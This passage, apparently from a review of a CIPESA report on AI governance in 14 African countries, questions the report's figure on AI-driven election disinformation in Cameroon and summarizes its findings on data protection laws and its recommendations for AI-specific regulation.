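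At least one of CIPESA's claims looks unreliable. It reports more than 50 instances of complex disinformation campaigns using AI during Cameroon's 2024 municipal elections, but cites a declaration from June 2023.

The legal findings are firmer because anyone can check them against each country's laws. None of the 14 countries had a law specifically on AI. All but Mozambique and Namibia had data protection laws, which cover some uses of personal information by AI systems. CIPESA recommends dedicated AI laws, independent bodies that can audit AI systems, and mandatory, published human rights impact assessments for high-risk uses.
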